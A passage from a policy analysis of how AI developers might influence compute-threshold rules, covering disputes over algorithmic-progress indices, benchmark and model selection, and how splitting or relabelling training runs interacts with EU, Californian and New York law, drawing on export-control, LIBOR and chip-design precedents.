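Anson Ho, the lead author of both statistical studies, has since written in an Epoch AI newsletter that his best guess is 10 a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. He calls the evidence "pretty shoddy" and says his guess might change from day to day. A regulator could reasonably be just as unsure, but it would have to put one number in the rule.

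### How much the method changes the answer

Estimates also disagree when different methods are applied to the same data. Ho and colleagues tried several methods on their 2025 dataset and got these central results. A distilled model is trained on the outputs of a larger model.

| Method | Progress a year | Threshold after one year (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| k from all models, following the most capable ones | 2.7 | 3.7 × 10^25 |
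| k from all models, following the most efficient ones | 3.5 | 2.9 × 10^25 |
| k from model families, including distilled models | 5 | 2.0 × 10^25 |
| k from model families, without distilled models (main method) | 6 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| Main method, following the most efficient models | 9 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| Direct comparison of equally capable models | 10 | 1.0 × 10^25 |
| One regression on compute and release date | 20 | 5.0 × 10^24 |

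The study gives reasons to doubt most of these methods. Estimating k from all models makes progress look too slow, because newer models tend to have both more compute and better algorithms, so some of the algorithms' effect is attributed to compute. For the same reason, it is hard to separate the two effects with the single regression. The direct comparison often relies on very few models. A developer that disliked a figure could therefore often quote the study against it.

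### Which benchmarks count

Developers tune their models to do well on the tests they advertise, so scores on those tests may rise faster than general ability. An index built on them would then overstate progress and lower the threshold too far. Ho and colleagues tested for this effect by comparing benchmarks on which leading developers had published results with benchmarks on which none had. Models scored 0.12 capability units higher on the first group, equal to about a fifth of a year's progress at the frontier, but the difference was not statistically significant.

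A bias that the study could not reliably distinguish from chance could still halve a threshold set by an index. If tuning for benchmarks added 0.12 units to the scores of new models and nothing to those of old ones, measured progress would double, because e^(0.12/0.168) is about 2. A developer that wants a high threshold therefore has reason to ask for benchmarks that nobody has tuned for, which is also sound statistical practice.

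By contrast, an index that keeps a saturated benchmark will understate progress, because leading models already score close to the maximum and further improvement hardly shows. Errors in the questions can cause this earlier by lowering the highest score a model can achieve. Frontier developers gain most from keeping such tests, because the unrecorded improvement is theirs.

The mix of skills matters too. Anthropic's Claude models did better than their overall capability predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one for identifying places from images, while Google's Gemini models did the reverse. If coding improves fastest, an index weighted towards coding will fall fastest, and will then cover models that are stronger at other skills. The developers of those models would want coding to count for less. They could achieve that without removing any tests if a non-coding benchmark were split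 into two of similar difficulty, which roughly doubles its weight in this method.

### Which models count

All three model families that Ho and colleagues used to estimate k were versions of Meta's Llama. Used alone, the original Llama models gave an estimate of fivefold progress a year, Llama 2 fourfold and Llama 3.1 twentyfold. The researchers were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to exclude it. Any developer could make a fair case for excluding it, which would raise the one-year threshold from 1.7 × 10^25 to between 2.0 × 10^25 and 2.5 × 10^25. Meta had this much influence only because it had published several sizes of each model with enough detail to compare them. Another company could gain similar influence over an index by publishing a family of models that gave a convenient slope.

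The regulator would also have to choose whether to base the index on the average developer or the best one. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) separates industry-wide progress from the advantages of particular developers. Shared progress reduced the compute needed to reach a given capability by a factor of 7.5 over the period studied, while differences in developers' own technology accounted for gaps of up to 61 times. An index of shared progress would keep the threshold higher and, like one based on the median developer, help the most efficient developer most. Less efficient developers would also prefer it, because a threshold based on the leader's methods would cover their models even when those were much weaker than the leader's.

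### Post-training, inference and data

Developers now do much of their work after the main training run, for example by training a model to reason before it answers. Counting the gains from this post-training would lower the threshold. If progress were a factor of 3 a year before post-training and another factor of 3 a year from post-training, the combined factor would be 9, and a threshold of 10^26 would fall to 1.1 × 10^25 after one year. The post-training figure comes from Anthropic's safety policy, and Epoch AI notes that the company called it an informal estimate and gave no reasoning. Epoch AI's list also includes an estimate that early reasoning models brought a one-off gain of roughly tenfold on some science and mathematics tests.

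Companies that rely heavily on post-training could ask the regulator to leave the gains from it out of the index. They could argue that reasoning models use more computation each time they answer a question, so part of the gain comes from moving compute from training to inference, the running of a finished model. This objection is sound if the index is meant to measure total cost, but weaker if the threshold is meant to limit capability, because someone with a harmful purpose may be willing to pay for a longer answer. If the regulator did count these gains, small developers that could not afford much post-training would face a threshold lowered by methods they did not use.

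An index could instead follow the cost of running models. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reviews an estimate that, after allowing for cheaper hardware, better algorithms reduced the cost of reaching a given score by a factor of about 3 a year for open-weight models, which anyone can download. That rate matches the older training figure, but *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* attributes the fall in running costs mainly to distillation, in which small models copy ever better large ones. If so, the two rates could easily diverge, and developers would then argue for whichever was lower.

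If a statute referred only to "algorithmic" progress, a developer could argue that gains from better data did not count. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* puts improvements to the core learning method since 2018 at about 30% a year, apart from two large advances: the Transformer, the design behind current language models, and a better balance between model size and training data. At 30% a year, a threshold of 10^26 would fall only to 7.7 × 10^25 after one year. Ho suspects that most recent gains came from better data, including text generated by other models. Legislators who want to hold capability constant should define progress as the fall in compute needed for a given capability, whatever the cause.

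### Frontier or catch-up progress

A threshold that holds capability constant depends on catch-up progress, which is the decline in the compute needed to match a given older model. Catch-up progress includes help from existing models, such as distillation. It gives the lowest thresholds, but it fits the index's purpose better than a measure of how much algorithmic advances improve the most capable models, which is what AI forecasters often want to know.

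Developers could reasonably object to the figures of 16 and 60, though. Some of the lines start with a model that used far more compute than it needed, which makes the next model look like a breakthrough. Ho and colleagues note that GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed similarly and used around a fifth of the training compute. At that rate, compute requirements would fall by a factor of 5^12, or more than 200 million, in a year. The method also picks the model that appears to have used the least compute, so an estimate that is wrongly low can determine the trend. Developers of small, cheap models have the most to lose from a catch-up index, because it could bring them under the rule within a year or two. They might argue that a model distilled from a larger one doesn't show what a newcomer could do alone, because it depends on the larger model.

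### The scale of the measurement

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that better algorithms can save a larger proportion of compute in large runs than in small ones, whereas most estimates assume the proportion is the same. Compared with an older design, modern methods gave a total gain of 7.9 times in runs of about 10^15 FLOP. Extending the trend to 10^23 FLOP gives a gain of more than 20,000 times. Most of that gain came from the switch to the Transformer, whose advantage grows with scale, so developers could record "progress" for years just by training larger versions of the same design.

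*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats this result as conclusive evidence against the usual equation. Ho, writing in the Epoch AI newsletter, finds the result persuasive but points out that the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, so the last five factors of ten are extrapolated.

A developer that wants a high threshold could ask the regulator to rely on controlled experiments instead of observational data. Such experiments isolate the effect of an algorithm, but universities and regulators can usually afford only small ones, which would miss gains that appear at compute levels near the threshold. The companies that can afford larger experiments have an interest in the result.

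### Smoothing and the review date

Gundlach and colleagues also found long periods of small improvements and occasional large jumps. Suppose progress is a factor of 1.5 in each of the first two years and 12 in the third. Without smoothing, a threshold of 10^26 at the start of the third year falls to 8.3 × 10^24 by the end of it. If the regulator uses a three-year geometric average, the threshold falls only threefold, to 3.3 × 10^25. If annual progress then returns to 1.5, the average stays at 3 for two more years, after which both thresholds are 3.7 × 10^24.

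Smoothing gives developers two years of higher thresholds just after a breakthrough. Developers with a large training run ready gain the most, and the benefit ends once the smoothed and unsmoothed thresholds meet. A regulator could still have good reason to accept smoothing, because it makes a single mistaken estimate less damaging.

The cut-off date for data can matter as much. An index that compared Grok 4 directly with GPT-5 would show a fivefold gain if it included models released by the end of August 2025, but no gain if it stopped at the end of July. A developer could argue for the earlier date by saying that independent testers need time to check a new model. It could also delay a release until after the cut-off, which would have much the same effect as withholding the method.

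### Export limits on powerful computers

The United States has already repeatedly revised a computing threshold under pressure from industry. In the 1990s, companies needed a licence to export computers to certain countries if the machines exceeded a speed limit, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). As ordinary computers became faster, a fixed limit began to cover machines that many businesses could buy, so the limit had to rise to keep covering only exceptional ones. An AI compute threshold has to fall to hold capability constant, but the regulated firms benefit from a higher number in both cases.

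Computer makers argued that the limits cost them sales without protecting anyone, because buyers could get similar machines elsewhere. In January 1996 the government relaxed the controls and divided countries into four tiers. For the tier that included China, India and Russia, sales to civilian buyers needed a licence only above 7,000 MTOPS. In 1999 Apple used the rule in an advertisement, boasting that the government classed its new desktop computer as a weapon.

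The decision relied on a Stanford University study, which concluded that such computers were too widely available to control. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found in *Export Controls* (1998) that the study lacked evidence for its conclusion and had not assessed how countries of concern might use the computers for military purposes. According to GAO's *Export Controls* testimony on a companion report, American manufacturers had reported losing no sales to foreign competitors in that tier. The Commerce Department defended the policy at a hearing recorded in the U.S. Senate's *GAO Report on High Performance Computers* (1998).

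The government nevertheless changed the limits in July 1999, twice in 2000, and again in January 2001 and January 2002. A 1997 law required the President to justify changes to Congress. GAO tried to check the reasons given for the July 1999 levels but could not, because the government relied on the terms "widely available" and "uncontrollable" without defining them. GAO's *Export Controls* review of the two changes in 2000 criticised the government for considering only some military uses. GAO's *Export Controls* (2001) made a similar criticism of the January 2001 change.

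In 2002 the limit rose from 85,000 to 190,000 MTOPS, about 27 times the civilian limit of 1996. The government justified the increase by predicting that servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium chips would soon be widely available. When GAO checked, this had not happened. IT World Canada reported that only one of the ten companies GAO surveyed had such a system, and that GAO blamed part of the weakness in the government's case on "inadequate information provided by the computer industry."

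The industry was partly right, however. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) concluded that the controls were ineffective because a country could link many uncontrolled computers into a cluster more powerful than the limit allowed. GAO also called MTOPS outdated and invalid, and recommended that a panel of experts consider alternatives. The government replaced MTOPS in 2006. The old limits may well have been unenforceable, but this did not show that 190,000 MTOPS was the right new limit.

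An index would avoid part of this problem because it would use measured progress rather than companies' forecasts of their own products, but it could easily repeat the rest. "Algorithmic progress" is as open to interpretation as "widely available" unless the rule defines it, and GAO's repeated criticism did not prevent the next increase.

### An index built on firms' own estimates

The London Interbank Offered Rate (LIBOR) shows that firms can manipulate an index that affects their profits if they supply its numbers. Each day, a panel of large banks estimated what it would cost them to borrow from other banks. The administrator discarded the highest and lowest quarter of the estimates and averaged the rest. In 2012 British and American authorities fined Barclays about £290 million for false submissions, some meant to help its traders and others to make the bank look healthier during the financial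 crisis.

After a government review, Britain brought LIBOR under regulation and pressed banks to base their submissions on real transactions. But banks were making few of the loans LIBOR measured, so many submissions still relied on judgement. Regulators then moved markets to rates calculated from actual deals, and the dollar LIBOR panel closed in June 2023. An AI index could likewise use chip records and tests run by the regulator instead of developers' estimates of their own progress. Discarding extreme answers would help less than it did with LIBOR, because there are fewer leading AI developers than there were banks on the main panels.

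### Lobbying over AI thresholds so far

No developer has yet had an index to lobby over, but the dispute over California's SB 1047, which was later vetoed, was similar. As introduced in February 2024, the bill would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It would also have covered any later model expected to perform as well on common benchmarks as one trained with that much compute in 2024, which amounted to an effective-compute threshold. Start-ups, investors and open-source developers objected that the bill would cover cheaper and cheaper models over time. The sponsor removed the performance clause and limited coverage to models that cost more than $100 million to train.

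The objection was reasonable, because the clause would have brought smaller companies under the bill over time. The amendment also removed the bill's only automatic adjustment for better algorithms. Governor Newsom then criticised the bill in his veto message for focusing on the largest and most expensive models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

Most of the other documented lobbying concerned who should be regulated and how heavily. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 and argued for federal rules instead. Anthropic sought changes to how the bill would be enforced, and later said the amended version's benefits probably outweighed its costs. In New York, a political committee funded partly by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, campaigned against Alex Bores, a sponsor of the RAISE Act, when he ran for Congress. The campaign is evidence of how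 much money the industry will spend to influence AI rules, but it doesn't show that anyone tried to influence a measurement.

The French company Mistral and the German company Aleph Alpha argued against strict EU rules for general-purpose models in 2023, and the French, German and Italian governments called for self-regulation. The final compromise reserved the heaviest duties mainly for models above the 10^25 threshold, which no European model was then known to have passed. European developers would therefore have had more to lose from a falling threshold than from the original one.

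The next dispute in the United States may be over benchmarks. A June 2026 executive order set up a voluntary government review of advanced models before release and called for benchmarking criteria to identify "covered frontier models". Mondaq reported that the government had not yet published the criteria or the procedures. It also described officials' contacts with developers about particular models, including a reported request that OpenAI stagger the release of GPT-5.6. Mondaq did not report lobbying over the criteria, but companies already in such discussions could easily comment on them, and outsiders would not know what they had asked for.

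### Who pays for the measurements

Developers also fund some of the research that a regulator would use. Google DeepMind paid for the 2025 study by Ho and colleagues, and two of the study's five authors worked there. The study discloses this and makes its code public. Its estimate of 6 a year was twice the earlier figure, whereas a developer trying to keep a threshold high would want a lower estimate. The funding is therefore not evidence of bias in this case, but a regulator that adopted the method would rely on work paid for by a company it regulates.

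OpenAI has ties to two of the five benchmarks that Epoch AI ran itself for the study. It released SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repairs, and funded FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems. Epoch AI disclosed the funding only in December 2024, when OpenAI announced a high score on the test, and some of the mathematicians who wrote problems had not known about it. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions, although Epoch AI said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on them.

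Good benchmarks cost a lot to write, and developers are among the few organisations willing to pay. If a regulator refused all developer-funded tests, its index would be noisier because it would use fewer measurements. The regulator could instead accept these tests on condition that the funder could not see the questions, influence publication or withdraw the test. A levy on all covered developers could pay for new tests without giving any one company influence over them.

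### Technical comment and manipulation

A regulator needs developers to comment on its methods because they know things about training that few outsiders do. A company that shows why Llama 3.1 gives a misleading slope helps the regulator, even if the company also gains from a higher threshold. Others can judge the company's argument regardless of its motive if they can see the data and repeat the calculation.

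Manipulation involves deceiving the regulator about the evidence, for example by reporting false compute figures, submitting only the test results that suggest slow progress, secretly paying for a favourable study, or deliberately underperforming on a test. Selective advocacy falls between manipulation and honest comment, because everything the company says is true but it mentions only the methods that help it. Regulators cannot ban selective advocacy without banning most lobbying, but they can make it easier to spot by requiring each company to state what threshold its preferred method would produce, and by publishing the answer.

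Regulators can compare a company's positions over time. If a developer asks to exclude distilled models in a year when they show fast progress and to include them in a year when they show slow progress, regulators should give the developer's technical arguments less weight. A consistent position is better evidence of good faith, although a company could consistently favour a method that it expects to always give a low figure.

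### Making the index harder to influence

The regulator could fix its method, including the benchmarks, models, smoothing period and cut-off date, before it sees the year's data. Any later change would apply only from the following review, and companies would find it harder to predict that far ahead who would gain from it. Benchmarks saturate too quickly for a list to last many years, so the rule would also need a procedure for replacing them. The old and new benchmarks could run together for a year, with enough models tested on both to put the results on one scale.

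No single method is reliable enough to use alone. The seven methods in the earlier table give a median of 6. If a developer persuaded the regulator to drop the method that gives 20, the median would fall only to 5.5. A developer would have to discredit several methods to change the median much, although it could still lobby over which methods went on the initial list.

Better data would require audits, because compute figures can depend on developers' own estimates. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on a developer's own models, calculates training compute from the hardware used and the share of peak speed the chips achieved. The developer estimated this share from smaller training runs, at 85% for one stage and 35% for another. If the true figure for the second stage were 50%, that stage's compute would be over 40% higher. An auditor could check such estimates against the chips' records.

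Developers would also have conflicting incentives when reporting these figures. Overstating a new model's compute makes its algorithms look less efficient, which keeps the threshold high, but it also makes the model more likely to exceed the threshold. A company whose model is far above or far below the threshold can overstate its compute more safely, so auditors should also check models that are not close to it.

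Limiting how much the threshold can change at each review would reduce what lobbyists could win. Suppose the threshold must fall by a factor of at least 1.5 and at most 4 each year. Estimates that yearly progress is a factor of 6, 16 or 60 would then all lower it from 10^26 to 2.5 × 10^25, and companies would gain nothing by arguing over which was right. But if true progress were a factor of 6 a year, the threshold would be 1.5 times too high after one year and 2.25 times too high after two. The regulator could carry the missing part of each cut forward, but this would close the gap only once progress slowed to below a factor of 4 a year. Lobbyists would also target the limits, though in the legislature and much less often than once a year.

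The rule needs to specify what happens if the regulator has not settled a dispute by the review date. If the old threshold stays in force, any company that benefits from it has a reason to prolong the dispute with new objections, requests for data and court cases. The law could instead cut the threshold by a factor of 3 by default, and the regulator would correct it in either direction once it had finished its work. A developer that believed progress had been slower than this cut implies would then have a reason to hand over its data quickly.

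## Splitting and relabelling training runs

While withholding and lobbying can keep a threshold high, splitting and relabelling lower the training compute a developer reports for its model. Splitting divides one large total into several smaller ones, and relabelling leaves some of the computation out. How much either tactic can lower the reported figure depends on what the rule counts as training compute.

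### What goes into the total

All existing rules count pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text from a very large collection. The developer then usually fine-tunes the model on smaller sets of chosen examples. It may also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. Much of the data for these later stages now comes from other models, and producing it also takes computation.

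The EU has the broadest rule on which computation counts towards a threshold. A recital to the AI Act includes all computation meant to improve the model before deployment, such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. PPC Land summarises the test as whether computation contributes directly to updating the model's parameters. Generating synthetic data does not clearly meet that test, because the parameters change only when the developer trains on the data. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question authoritatively.

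California's SB 53 counts compute from the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". It doesn't mention synthetic data, distillation or failed runs. New York's amended RAISE Act largely adopted California's approach, and this comparison assumes that New York counts compute the same way.

| Computation | EU | California and New York |
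|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Counted | Counted |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counted | Counted |
| Generating synthetic data | Counted | Not mentioned |
| Training a larger model from which the developer distils this one | Counted | Not mentioned |
| Training several models that the developer then merges | Probably counted | Unclear |
| Failed runs | Probably not counted | Not mentioned |
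| Answering customers' questions | Not counted | Not counted |

Reinforcement learning shows why parameter updates alone would be a poor boundary for training compute. As a rule of thumb, a model needs about two operations per parameter to produce a token and about six to learn from it. If the developer trains on a quarter of the tokens, learning adds an average of 1.5 operations per parameter for each token produced. Producing the model's attempts at tasks then accounts for 57% of the computation, so a developer that counted only the updates would report less than half of the total. That would be hard to defend, because the model has to produce the attempts before it can learn from them.

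The boundary between training and inference is harder to draw. A company may answer customers' questions for months and then train its next model on the best answers. Counting all of that inference toward the new model's total would include a great deal of computation that has nothing to do with the model's ability, but counting none of it would exempt the computation that produced some of its training data. A sensible rule would count the computation used to generate the outputs that the developer trains on, but the developer would have to keep records of that computation before it knew which outputs it would use.

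Failed runs raise a similar problem. If a developer restarts a crashed run from a saved copy, the earlier computation still contributes to the finished model. If the developer abandons the run and deletes the parameters, it keeps only what it learned. Counting abandoned runs would penalise developers for bad luck and make the compute total a weaker indicator of capability, but excluding them requires some evidence that nothing from them went into a later model.

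Merging combines the parameters of several models. If those models share a pre-training run, adding up their compute totals counts that run more than once. Suppose a developer makes two versions of a model from one pre-training run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP, uses a further 10^25 to train each, and merges them. The two versions' totals add up to 1.2 × 10^26, which is above California's threshold, even though the developer performed only 7 × 10^25 operations, which is below it.

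### Models trained on other models

According to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), the EU compute total for a distilled model includes the computation that went into the larger model it was distilled from. The same applies to quantisation, which stores a model's parameters less precisely so that the model needs fewer computing resources to run.

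Suppose a company uses 5 × 10^24 FLOP to distil a model that took 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train. The EU counts both amounts toward the smaller model's total, which comes to 3.05 × 10^26 FLOP, about thirty times the threshold. Without the larger model's training compute, the total would be half the threshold.

Counting all of the larger model's training compute towards the smaller model probably overstates what the smaller one can do, since a distilled model is usually weaker than its source. A company that distils another firm's model may also not know how much compute that firm used. Web text now contains so much model output that almost any new model learns something from older ones, so the rule needs to separate deliberate distillation from ordinary data collection.

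New York's legislature tried another approach in the version of the RAISE Act it passed in 2025. A model distilled from a frontier model also counted as a frontier model if its own compute cost exceeded $5 million. The company needed to know only whether the larger model was covered, and models distilled for less stayed outside the rule.

A re-estimated index should treat distillation the same way the rule's compute count does. Suppose the regulator leaves out the larger model's compute when it measures progress, but includes it when it decides which models are covered. Distillation would then lower the threshold substantially, and distilled models would exceed it by an even wider margin.

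### One model under each rule

Suppose a developer uses 6 × 10^25 FLOP for pre-training. It then uses 2 × 10^25 FLOP to generate and check synthetic data, and 3 × 10^25 FLOP for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with that data. The three stages total 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP.

| Rule | Compute counted (FLOP) | Threshold (FLOP) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | 1.1 × 10^26 | 10^25 | Covered |
| California and New York, without synthetic data | 9 × 10^25 | 10^26 | Not covered |
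| California and New York, with synthetic data | 1.1 × 10^26 | 10^26 | Covered |
| MIRI's draft treaty | 6 × 10^25 for pre-training, 3 × 10^25 for further training | 10^24 and 10^23 | Prohibited |

The American result depends on whether the compute used to generate the data counts, and the California text doesn't mention that compute. A developer could leave it out in good faith, and a regulator could argue just as reasonably that generating the data was part of fine-tuning.

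The EU total is well above the threshold, but it would be close for a smaller model. If each stage were a tenth of the size, the total would be 1.1 × 10^25, and the model would pass the threshold only during the last stage. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* notes, however, that a provider may have to notify the Commission before training ends if it can reasonably foresee that the model will pass the threshold. California's definition of a frontier developer also counts compute that the developer intends to use.

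Under the other rules, a developer near the threshold gains by keeping later stages separate from the first, but MIRI's separate limits can give the opposite incentive. If each stage were a hundredth of the size, pre-training would take 6 × 10^23 FLOP, below the treaty's main limit of 10^24. The last stage would take 3 × 10^23, three times the limit for further training of an existing model. The developer would then prefer to call the last stage part of the original run, because the combined 9 × 10^23 is still below the main limit. A treaty with two limits therefore must define when the original run ends.

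### When another company changes the model

Suppose a second company carries out the last two stages of the full-size example. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a model becomes a provider if the change is significant. The Commission expects a change to be significant when it uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the company doesn't know the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10^23 FLOP for an ordinary general-purpose model and a third of 10^25 FLOP for one with systemic risk, according to Mayer Brown.

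In the example, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning alone come to half of the pre-training compute, so the second company would probably become a provider. The *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* on artificialintelligenceact.eu explains that such a company's documentation and copyright duties cover only the modification. But if the model poses systemic risk, the company takes on all the systemic-risk duties.

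The result in California is less clear, because the law defines a frontier developer by the compute it has itself used or intends to use. In the example, the first company used 6 × 10^25 FLOP and the second used at most 5 × 10^25, so there might be no frontier developer even though the model is above the threshold. The law already combines the revenue of affiliated companies when it defines a large developer. The legislature could also combine the compute of affiliated companies, and of unaffiliated companies that work together on one model.

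The EU's one-third test also becomes looser, relative to the threshold, each time the threshold falls. If the original model used 9 × 10^25 FLOP, a modification can use up to 3 × 10^25 before it reaches a third. That is three times the EU's current threshold for a new model, and would be nine times the threshold after a threefold cut. A modification may matter with far less compute, because techniques applied after the main training run can improve a model substantially while using little compute. A limit set in FLOP, like MIRI's, could fall along with the main threshold. The rule should also specify whether to add together the compute used in successive modifications by different companies.

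### What a falling threshold changes

If a developer divides a run into equal parts that each stay at or below the threshold, it needs at least this many:

parts = total training compute / threshold

The table assumes that the threshold starts at 10^26 FLOP and falls threefold a year, and that algorithmic progress is also threefold a year. The last column is for a developer that increases its compute fourfold a year, about the rate of growth for the largest runs.

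| Years from start | Threshold (FLOP) | Parts, run of fixed size | Parts, fixed capability | Parts, compute growing fourfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10^26 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 3 | 1 | 12 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 9 | 1 | 144 |

As the threshold falls, a developer that keeps doing training runs of 10^26 FLOP has to split each run into more parts, which takes more coordination and leaves more records. A developer that only wants the same capability needs less compute each year, so it never has to split a run as long as its compute needs fall as fast as the threshold. If the threshold fell to a quarter of its level each year while the compute needed only halved, the number of parts would double annually. Frontier developers have the least to gain from splitting, because they could not plausibly present 144 parts of one project as separate models.

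Splitting a run into separately trained parts also usually produces a worse model than a single run of the same total size. Based on The Future Society's figures for a run of 10^26 FLOP, a split that wasted just 1% of the computation would cost more than compliance, even if the run used up only a tenth of the hardware's value. Relabelling wastes no computation, so developers are more likely to use it in response to light duties. Under a ban, even an inefficient split could be worthwhile.

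Falling thresholds also bring smaller developers under the rules. At peak speed, about 530 A100 chips could finish a run of 10^24 FLOP in ten weeks, a hundredth of the number needed for 10^26. Many more companies can afford that, and these companies are less likely than the large laboratories to have staff who track compute. They are also more likely to start from somebody else's model, so they will need the difficult rules on distillation and modification more often.

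Some of these developers will report too little by mistake. A regulator could give them a simple default, such as counting every hour of chip time on a project at a standard rate. The default should slightly overestimate compute, so that a developer near the threshold has a reason to keep better records and submit its own figure. According to Mayer Brown, the EU guidelines accept any method of estimation, so the regulator should also ask each developer to keep to one method. Otherwise a developer could choose whichever method gave the lowest total for each new model.

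### Chips designed to fit export limits

American controls on AI chips show how quickly a company can design a product to fit a computing limit. The October 2022 rule restricted exports to China of chips that exceeded limits on both processing performance and the speed at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. Processing performance was calculated as trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers involved.

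Nvidia's A100 scored 4,992 against a performance limit of 4,800, and its link speed was exactly at the limit of 600 gigabytes per second. About a month after the rule came out, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processing performance but a link speed of 400. It later modified its more powerful H100 in the same way to make the H800. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 on about 2,000 H800s, so the slower links didn't prevent a Chinese company from training a strong model.

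| Chip | Processing performance | Link speed (GB/s) | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Restricted from October 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | Allowed in 2022, restricted from October 2023 |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | Allowed in 2022, restricted from October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | Allowed in 2023, licence required from April 2025 |

A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised the rule, replacing link speed with performance density, which is processing performance divided by chip area. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) adds that chips below the new limits could fall into a "gray zone", where the seller had to notify the government before exporting them.

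Nvidia then designed the H20, which scored 2,368, just under the limit of 2,400 for chips of its density. The H20 was much slower than the H800 at training, but its fast memory made it good at running finished models. Its specifications were public, but the government took about eighteen months to respond. It told Nvidia in April 2025 that exports would need a licence, then said in July that it would grant licences. A regulator would find it harder to notice a training run designed to stay under a limit, because developers don't publish their training plans.

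Regulators can also set limits to fit existing products. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security allowed case-by-case review of exports to China of chips with performance below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. It named Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. AMD's published specifications put the MI325X at about 20,900, so the agency may well have chosen the number to fit a chip already on sale. Regulators could likewise set a compute threshold just above the compute used to train one company's existing model.

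Nvidia broke no law by selling the A800 and H20, and the H20, the later chip, was considerably weaker at the work the government wanted to restrict. Designing a product to fit a limit doesn't always mean the rule has failed. A developer that trains a smaller model to stay below a threshold also does what the threshold was meant to encourage, provided it really used less compute.

Two of the government's remedies would carry over to training. One is a notification zone below the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP and developers must report any run above a third of that. A project of 9 × 10^25 FLOP split into four equal runs would then produce four reports of 2.25 × 10^25 each, and the regulator could ask whether the runs belonged together.

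The other remedy is to put the burden of proof on the developer. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures* describes a rule under which the government presumes that certain chips made with advanced processes are restricted, unless the manufacturer rebuts that presumption in one of three ways. Regulators could similarly presume that all work on a training cluster during a project counted towards the model's compute, and let the developer subtract whatever it could show was something else. This would discourage relabelling, but it would be hard on small companies that keep poor records.

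### Rented chips and linked data centres

As the controls on buying chips tightened, Chinese companies could rent them abroad instead. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose in the rankings of advanced-chip importers. An October 2023 rule restricted exports to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China, but did not expressly mention the sale of computing time. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had advised that providing computational capacity fell outside its rules, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out. Whether the government restricted a computation could therefore depend on whether the customer owned or rented the chip.

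The November 2026 chip rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), changed that. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that provides a large amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries. The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance, or about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), which cites TechCrunch.

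An operator can't avoid the limit by spreading chips over several buildings, because the rule adds up capacity across "linked data centers". Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes these as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. The distance between them doesn't matter under this test, which makes sense because companies increasingly train across sites. Tom's Hardware's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* (2026) reports that Google intends to treat a whole campus as a single system, and that Cisco and Marvell are developing equipment to connect clusters in different regions.

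According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the rule also covers customers outside the restricted countries that train or provide models for companies in those countries, and affiliates whose ultimate parent is headquartered there. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that chips already installed abroad can need a new authorisation if the data centre starts using them for a restricted customer.

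Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider whether to separate the computing power that serves restricted customers. Real separation makes the chips less useful for one large run, even though it may look like splitting, which is why the link test works well. The test works less well where a developer trains parts of a model in unconnected data centres and combines them afterwards, because the data centres need not share any work. A rule about models would also have to take into account whether parameters or outputs from one run went into another.

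The chip rule also differs from a compute threshold because it limits the speed of the hardware, not the total number of operations. At 16-bit precision, 12 million units is equivalent to 7.5 × 10^17 operations per second. Chips running at that peak rate for a year would perform 2.4 × 10^25 operations, more than twice the EU's threshold, and running them for two years would double the total. A regulator applying a compute threshold therefore has to add up computation over time as well as across sites.

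Ownership needs a similar test. Another American export rule extends restrictions on listed firms to companies in which they hold at least 50%, "individually or in the aggregate", so several listed firms can't avoid the rule by each holding a smaller stake. The government suspended it for a year, to 9 November 2026, after trade negotiations with China, according to K&L Gates' *White House Announces One-Year Suspension Of BIS Affiliates Rule* (2025). Common ownership would be useful evidence that two AI training runs were related, but independent companies can also contract to train one model together.

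### How banks add up related payments

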